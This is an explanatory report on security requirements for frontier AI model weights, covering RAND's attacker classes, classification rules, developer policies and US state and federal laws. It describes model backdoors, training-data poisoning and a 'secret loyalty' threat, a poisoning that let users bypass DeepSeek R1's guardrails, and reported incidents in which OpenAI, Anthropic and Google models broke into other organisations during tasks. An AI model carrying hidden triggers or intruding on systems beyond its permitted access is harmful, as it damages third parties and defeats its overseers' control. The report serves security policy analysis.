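# Government security requirements for training frontier AI, and whether models can be handled as classified information

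## What has to be protected, from whom, and what classification means

Frontier models are AI models at least as capable as any others that exist when they are developed. A small number of private companies train them, mostly to sell access. Hackers, weapons programmes and spies could use the same models, so security researchers and policy analysts have urged governments to set minimum legal standards for how those companies protect them from theft and tampering. Some proposals go further and would treat the models as classified information, meaning information that a government has formally marked secret, with legal limits on who may see it and where it may be stored.

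### What a training run produces

A language model is a very long mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are random when training starts. The developer's computers feed text through the function, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored as a huge but ordinary computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without its developer.

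Training a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report from a US policy research organisation that set the terms for most of this debate, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with finished weights cost an estimated half a cent or less. Both models are old now, but stealing weights still spares a thief the cost of training. To use the weights, the thief needs only some computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the function before training), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres, added that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training.

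Training runs also depend on algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, states that the computing power needed for a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain every year from better methods alone. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight can improve every model they train from then on, whereas stolen weights give them one model, ready to run.

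Weights are also much larger than descriptions of training methods, so limiting outgoing data protects them better. Weights run to terabytes, and if a developer caps the data leaving its servers at 100 kilobytes per second, one terabyte takes about 116 days to get out. A few lines of pseudocode describing a new training method would get out in a fraction of a second under the same cap, or an engineer could memorise them. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

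Training data, source code and keys also need protection. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so outsiders can often get it without breaking in. The greater worry is that someone will alter it. Source code contains some of their algorithmic insights. Keys are the passwords and cryptographic secrets that give access to everything else. A thief who steals encrypted weights can't use them without the key.

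### Theft, tampering and sabotage

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody has secretly changed it) and availability (it can be used when needed). Theft of a model is a failure of confidentiality. The developer still has its copy and may never learn that someone else has one.

Tampering compromises a model's integrity, and *AI Integrity*, a study from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes several forms of it. An attacker can slant a model's political views, which ordinary testing will probably catch. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model do something harmful, such as write insecure code. The worst case in the study is a "secret loyalty", where a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger. IAPS thought models might become capable of this in the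 near future. Backdoors already exist outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

Pliny did not have to enter DeepSeek's network to get poisoned text into its training data. A developer could train in an isolated facility and still bring in such text with the rest of its data, so isolation and secrecy protect less against tampering than against theft.

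Sabotage is meant to make the model worse or to wreck the training run. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people working on high-end security for US developers, thinks this threat will grow as AI systems take over AI research. If progress then speeds up further progress, losing a few weeks to sabotage could decide a race. She offered this as a possibility and said nobody knows how long a delay it would take to lose the race. Her argument implies that once a rival has equally good models, it has little reason to steal and a stronger reason to sabotage.

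### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. An SL3 system, for instance, can probably stop an OC3 operation. The levels are cumulative, and the last column of the table gives one of the many safeguards each level adds.

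| Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical examples | Level | One added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 | Multifactor authentication |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
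| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

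The proposals for isolated networks and cleared staff are meant to defend against OC5. Its thousand people have skills years ahead of anything public in hacking, human intelligence and physical break-ins. They use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, and the state can intercept communications for them and give them legal cover. Only a handful of targets in the world ever face an OC5 operation. OC4 operations are much more common, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 a year.

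It is unclear whether anyone would spend a billion dollars attacking an AI company, but specialists seem to take state attackers very seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) consulted more than 20 of them, and they ranked a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important item on the agenda. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, although deterrence policy isn't one of those firms' products. The ranking is a matter of opinion, and it gives no probability that an OC5 operation against a given developer is under way.

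RAND words its claims more cautiously towards the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the latter are right, a legal duty to reach SL5 would add very little security for the expense.

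The scale has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to write it into law. First, it covers theft of weights but not tampering, so a developer at SL5 could still ship a backdoored model. Second, its lists of safeguards are an estimate of the minimum needed to stop a given attacker, and RAND described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer can implement every listed safeguard and still lose its weights because someone left a second copy on a poorly guarded server.

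### What counts as a minimum security requirement

A minimum security requirement is a legal duty on developers above some threshold, for example of computing power used in training, to reach a stated level of cyber, physical and personnel security. It governs how a company protects its model but does not restrict what the model can do. A ban on models that help people build weapons would be a different kind of rule, because a company could comply with it and leave its weights unprotected. A company that met the security requirement could still sell anyone access to a dangerous model.

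Testing before release is a separate matter. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that set up a voluntary testing scheme. Developers give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), and agencies examine how dangerous the models are as hacking tools. The order expressly rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Even a compulsory test would come late for security purposes. The weights would already have been on the company's servers since training ended, and partly trained versions for longer, so a security duty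 has to apply before training starts.

Most of what developers do today is based on their own policies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models, and often how it will secure them. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of this practice into law, but most of it remains voluntary, and companies can change their own policies.

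### How classification works

The main US rules on secret information come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official with written authority to classify decides that information needs protection and assigns it a level. The level is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official has to be able to identify or describe that damage. The document carries its level, the official's name or identifier, the reason for classification, and a date or event that ends the secrecy.

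Anyone paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form" information that is already classified has to carry the marking over to the new text. If a model's weights were classified, that last phrase would raise the question of whether everything the model writes is classified too.

Information about nuclear weapons is classified under its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines it as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it.

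To see classified information, a person must hold a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. A clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that the person may have access. Need-to-know means that the person's job requires this particular information. Before showing a document to a colleague, its holder confirms who the colleague is, that the clearance is high enough and that the work calls for it. A Top Secret clearance therefore gives nobody a general right to read Top Secret files. For the most sensitive programmes, agencies restrict access further within a classification level. The best-known example is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources and methods. Each SCI compartment has its own list of people who may have access.

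The order defines need-to-know as need for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". This suits a ministry or an arms contractor, but fits poorly when an engineer wants to look at the weights because customers have complained that a chatbot is slow.

Classified material also has to stay in approved places. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building constructed to US government rules for handling highly classified material. Officials inspect and accredit it before anyone may use it, and visitors leave their phones outside. Computers that handle classified information count as national security systems. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Trump signs new order establishing cybersecurity principles for US national security systems* that President Trump re-established a committee in June 2026, under the director of the National Security Agency, to set baseline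 security rules for all such systems.

A SCIF and an air gap are different protections, though people often confuse them. An air gap separates a computer network from all outside networks, so data crosses it only when somebody deliberately moves it, for instance on a drive. Computers in a SCIF may be linked to other secure sites, and an air-gapped network may be in an ordinary office block. An air gap doesn't guarantee security either, since RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways to steal weights.

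Government staff and contractors who disclose classified information, even through negligence, risk a reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access. Officials who classify something in breach of the rules risk the same administrative penalties. Criminal penalties, including prison, come from separate statutes such as the Espionage Act of 1917.

### Three claims that people run together

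Calls to treat frontier models "like nuclear secrets" can mean that companies should guard models as well as governments guard secrets, that companies should follow the government's own procedures for guarding secrets, or that the models should legally be secrets. Someone can accept any one of these positions and reject the other two.

The claim about strength is the most modest. RAND's benchmark for SL5 is protection "equivalent to" what Top Secret and SCI material requires. Equivalent protection could come from hardware and software that no government agency has used, run by staff without security clearances.

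Thiergart, for example, wants that strength but doubts the procedures. She argued that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that the strict compartments of secret programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that companies cannot replace their many foreign engineers. By her own account, her staffing figures were informal impressions. She would reuse government methods where they can be adapted and invent new ones elsewhere. The history of espionage is another reason to distinguish procedure from strength. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes several US intelligence agencies, which already had clearances, SCIFs and need-to-know rules.

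Whether officials may classify a model that a company trained with its own money depends on separate legal tests. Marking a file Top Secret changes who controls it but does not by itself secure it. An official would decide who may see the weights and where they may go, and the company would need the government's permission to publish the model, sell it or even show it to a colleague.

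## Whether companies will secure their models without being required to

Companies that spend heavily on a model have reason to protect it from theft, so they would do some security work without any law. The case for a minimum security requirement depends on the claim that this voluntary security will be well below the level that would be best for everyone.

### The market-failure argument

The argument for requiring security is that developers will otherwise spend too little on preventing theft. Theft of a frontier model would harm people other than its developer, but developers mostly weigh their own losses. A developer that spends more anyway falls behind competitors that don't. A rule that binds all of them removes this disadvantage.

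Harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, leads companies to spend too little on security. Suppose, hypothetically, that a security measure costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the measure saves it $50 million a year on average, and a board that cares about profit will turn it down. If the same theft would do another $20 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure saves $250 million a year in total and is worth its cost to society as a whole. Better information would not change the board's decision, because the extra losses fall on other people.

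Nevo made this argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written in 2025 for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. He had earlier worked on RAND's report on model weights. As an example of harm to people outside the company, he described a foreign state planting backdoors in an American model for use in a war. The backdoors don't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has less reason to look for them. He called the effect of competition a race to the bottom, because a company that invests heavily in security is at a disadvantage unless the other market leaders do the same.

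A year earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called the same problem a tragedy of the commons in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that security measures that slow research by 10% might hurt a company that adopts them alone, but the country would gain if every company adopted them. He argued that the country benefits more from slightly slower progress that stays in the country than from full-speed progress that leaks immediately.

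His comparison assumes that everything leaks without the extra security and nothing leaks with it. Less extreme figures can reverse the answer. If 30% of American advances leak today, the country keeps 70 of every 100 units of progress to itself at full speed. At 90% speed, it has to cut leaks to about 22% to keep as much. If the new measures cut them only to 25%, it keeps 67.5 units. The answer depends on how much leaks now and how much the measures would stop, and there is no good public estimate of either.

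Neither writer asked for a legal minimum. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to adopt the security practices of secretive hedge funds immediately, and then to work with the government towards much stricter security: air-gapped data centres with the physical protection of military bases, researchers working in secure rooms for classified information (SCIFs), clearances with constant monitoring, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He wanted the same protection for the data centres that serve customers. He doubted that companies could manage this alone. He reported that one unnamed specialist thought China could probably still steal the weights after a crash security programme by private companies, if it made stealing them its top priority.

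Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national programme to make SL5 possible. Government agencies would develop better software auditing, tamper-resistant hardware and staff screening, and work towards secure data centres. The government would decide later whether to require SL5, pay for it or leave it to the companies.

A company can fall short of SL5 because meeting it would let competitors overtake the company, or because the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. A legal requirement addresses the first problem by binding competitors too, but it can't supply the hardware. If SL5 is still out of reach, as RAND judged it to be in 2024, a law requiring it immediately would in effect ban training.

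### What the developers promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted much the same reasoning in its own policy. Until February 2026, it had promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise because of what it called a collective action problem: if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* pointed out that some of these recommendations were once unilateral promises.

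The table's two columns differ widely on security. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for its current protections, which combine filters on dangerous requests with access controls and security measures.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
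| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on specific threats | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Complete "moonshot" security research projects, and log and analyse all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive |

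The column listing Anthropic's own commitments does not promise security against a state. In a 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 security standard at non-state attackers, and in May of that year it also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a government from the standard's scope. It reasoned that the dangers it was considering at the time came mostly from users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that some later safeguards, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve unilaterally. Even for the whole industry, it recommends SL4 rather than SL5, although it adds that the right level depends on which attackers remain outside any credible system of rules.

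In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably capable model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will match them or do better, and will delay development until it can. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player will cooperate as long as it is confident that the others will too. Companies in this position have less reason to cheat once a rule exists, which makes a regulator's job easier. But that confidence is hard to get. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its rivals have contained the risks, and companies have good reasons not to show each other how they guard their weights. An inspector could see those protections even when competitors can't.

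Nevo examined the policies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025 and found even weaker commitments. Google DeepMind planned to secure models to SL2 if they substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event, a level that would leave them vulnerable to crime syndicates and insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

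Much of what developers publish about safeguards concerns misuse by customers. OpenAI reported that its Astra model, which it rates "Critical" for hacking ability, refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement against misuse by customers, but it doesn't help prevent theft of the weights.

Published promises are also an imperfect guide to spending. A company may protect its models better than it has promised to, and would be foolish to publish all the details. Anthropic has published some, including a 2024 commitment to sweep its offices for hidden listening devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The policies do show that Anthropic, at least, thinks the industry should do more than Anthropic will promise to do alone.

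### The record of breaches

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that they knew of no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. That still seems true of the public record a year later. In most of the serious incidents of 2026, developers' own models broke into other organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. An OpenAI model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Google model got into three companies by guessing a password or finding credentials in a public repository.

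None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they show that a developer's failure to contain a model can harm third parties, which is a mild form of the externality. They also show that such failures can take months to become public. Google's model broke into the three companies in May, and Google disclosed it in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Copying weights is even harder to notice, so a year without a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none took place.

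The record is worse for algorithmic insights and code. Aschenbrenner quoted a US indictment alleging that a Google engineer named Ding pasted source code into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This was enough to escape immediate detection at Google, which Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security in the industry. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, according to TechRider's Romanian report *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*.

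More dramatic claims have less evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner also quoted, said he assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night, but the quoted passage contains no evidence for this. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 is more sober and probably more useful. In it, the company warns of attacks by states, pressure on employees and spies who apply for jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that any of this has happened.

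### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defences

The right amount to spend on security also depends on how much an attack costs to carry out, which seems to be falling fast. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI staff had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

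The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the part of the network that held the fictional company's research. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

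Such a run is well within the money and time available to RAND's weakest class of attacker, one person with several days and $1,000. This doesn't mean that an amateur can now steal a frontier model, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network was also small, and the task didn't involve getting terabytes of data out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "elite" ones.

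The result makes RAND's scale harder to use, because the scale depends on skill being expensive. If ten criminals can rent or steal the equivalent of many more specialists, a system built to stop a group of that size may no longer do so.

Defenders can use the same models, and usually get them first. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem. A proof covers every input within its scope, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Nevo had asked the US military's research agency for methods that organisations without specialists could use, and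 the project with Theorem looks like a large step towards them.

But a proof only guarantees the property that somebody chose to prove. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. In Zero Energy, AISI's engineers had set up a router wrongly, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Verified libraries would not have fixed that mistake. Nevo also expected attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate them, get approval and install them across critical systems. If he is right, cheaper proofs help most at companies that are already willing to act on them quickly.

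### Objections to a requirement

Frontier developers are now among the most valuable companies in the world, and one might expect them to protect their main asset. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion soon after it listed its shares in November 2026. If a theft reduced that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $13 billion, which would justify a great deal of security spending. Aschenbrenner himself cited quantitative trading firms as an example of private companies that keep their secrets, even though people told him that an hour's conversation would be enough to give away such a firm's advantage.

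The comparison with trading firms works for theft by a competitor. A trading firm that steals a strategy uses it in the same market, so the victim's profits fall. A foreign intelligence service can copy a model and secretly use it for hacking or weapons research without the developer losing any customers or its share price falling. Trading firms also seldom have to plan for a state operation involving a thousand people. Liability law could in principle make the developer pay for some of the harm to others, but a court would have to trace that harm to the stolen copy, and the damage might exceed everything the company owns. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules and add regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

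Openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a more serious doubt. Many of the best come from China. If they are nearly as good as the secret ones, a thief gains little. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On hacking, Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reported that AISI thinks openly released models may match the Astra results in 2027. If these estimates are right, better security would keep a model's abilities exclusive for several months, perhaps a year.

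Those months are valuable if, for example, a hospital or power company uses them to fix its software before the same hacking ability is free to everyone. The capability gap behind a lead of a given length may also be growing. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WSOC-TV reported. At that rate, six months covers as much progress as twelve used to. But the objection does weaken the case for protecting every frontier model for years. It suggests protecting the newest models strictly, including those a company has not released, and relaxing that protection once open models catch up. Protecting a model's weights also would not stop distillation, in which rivals keep pace by training their own models on a leading model's outputs.

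A third worry is that a legal standard would lock in outdated practices. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop and to ask the developer to make the case that it can stop them. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. A list of controls that a legislature adopted in 2025 would also have needed revisiting within about a year.

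One remedy is for the law to state the required result and let each company choose its methods. The difficulty then falls to whoever judges the company's argument that its methods are adequate, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A few measures are probably basic enough for the law to specify anyway, such as a ban on keeping model weights on employees' laptops, which is unlikely ever to become good practice.

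### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Most of the evidence that caution puts an AI company at a competitive disadvantage comes from people at the competing companies. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone (printed in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. People who want government action have a reason to describe the pressure as severe. But Anthropic also warned investors in a stock-market filing, where false statements carry legal risk, that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors.

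On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. He said no incident had prompted it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to security, alignment and monitoring, and Anthropic was moving well over 100 toward those areas.

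Anthropic was evidently willing to spend time and skilled people on its 18,000 security issues without a law requiring it to. But it still had that many to fix after years of talking about protecting its weights. It is unknown how many of the issues would have helped anyone steal a model.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay for the first company to act, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. Much of Anthropic's progress continues during the delay because it is still doing smaller-scale research. Lifland expected more from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before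 it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. By his estimate, this would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over that research.

Lifland estimated the effect on capabilities, and his figure doesn't measure how much harder the weights became to steal. The estimate complicates the market-failure argument, because if six weeks of security work delays a developer's progress by only a few days, the penalty for acting first is small, at least for measures of this kind, and competition is a weaker excuse for not taking them. The commercial cost could still be larger than the estimate implies, since customers may switch to whichever company releases first. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day,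 so it is hard to say how much of the rise had to do with the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. According to the same post, the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. That disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, but it doesn't help outsiders find out whether the new protections work, and it gives competitors little assurance that they could safely delay too.

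Amodei thinks that only legislation can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). An American law would keep companies that invest in security from falling behind their American rivals, but Chinese developers could still spend less on security and move faster. Amodei estimates that American developers' lead is at most a year, and usually less. Security work on the scale of the November delay would use up very little of that lead, but moving all frontier work onto isolated networks could use up much more.

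## Security duties that governments have imposed or asked for

As of December 2026, no American or European law requires a company to meet a named security level just because it trains a frontier model. Some existing rules require companies to report to the government, others require them to publish and follow a security policy, and the European Union requires "adequate" protection. Named standards have appeared only as conditions for something else, such as permission to export or a Pentagon contract.

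### Reporting security measures and thefts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on their security if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most later American rules have copied this threshold. The companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the training process from sophisticated threats, who held the finished weights, and which physical and cyber measures protected those weights. The order set no security standard, so a company could comply by truthfully reporting poor security. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

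Most reporting duties since then apply only after an incident. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would probably not have to report that a spy agency had copied its model.

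Federal proposals drop that condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. Another bill, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would allow seven days and cover only models that the Commerce Department designates as capable enough to pose significant risks, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. All these deadlines start when the developer discovers the breach, and the developer may never discover it if a thief has only copied the weights.

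### Publishing a policy and keeping to it

SB 53 mainly requires "large frontier developers" to publish a policy. These are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how it keeps insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring its unreleased weights without permission. This covers tampering with finished weights, which RAND's scale omits, but not poisoned training data or stolen algorithmic insights.

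The company chooses how much protection to promise. It could describe security that would stop a hobbyist but not a crime syndicate, and comply by doing what it described. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own policy, but there is no penalty for a weak policy, which gives company lawyers a reason to promise less. Publicity may encourage companies to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare policies. But companies may black out passages to protect their cybersecurity, and those passages are likely to be the most informative.

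SB 53 does not require inspections or outside audits of a company's security, so the state relies largely on employees to report problems, and the law protects them from retaliation. Its coverage of training is also incomplete. A company becomes subject to the law when it starts training its first sufficiently large model, but the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A half-trained model below that figure is arguably not covered, even though it may already be worth stealing.

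New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against sophisticated attackers. Hochul's amendments brought the text much closer to California's law. New York keeps a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and sets up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

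Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal version in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require a large developer's published framework to cover "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", which is nearly California's wording. The draft would also make the developer hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

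Another section of the draft would have Congress's audit office assess whether existing protections for model weights are sufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. This suggests that the sponsors do not know how good current security is. The draft would also override state laws aimed at AI development for three years, which could include all three state frontier laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

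Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft up, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. The new bill keeps the same phrase about weights and adds a rulemaking requirement that may matter more. Within 180 days of the bill's passage, an under secretary of commerce would have to issue regulations that set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and address every required topic. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that frameworks, which include model-weight cybersecurity, would have to meet these minimums.

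Under the bill, the under secretary could require every large developer to reach SL3 or SL4, which would be a true minimum security requirement, or could require only that each framework contain a chapter on security.

The FRONTIER Act would impose different checks depending on a developer's size. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed organisation to assess at least every six months whether their protections are adequate. Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, so an assessor could probably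 consider what thieves might do with poorly guarded weights.

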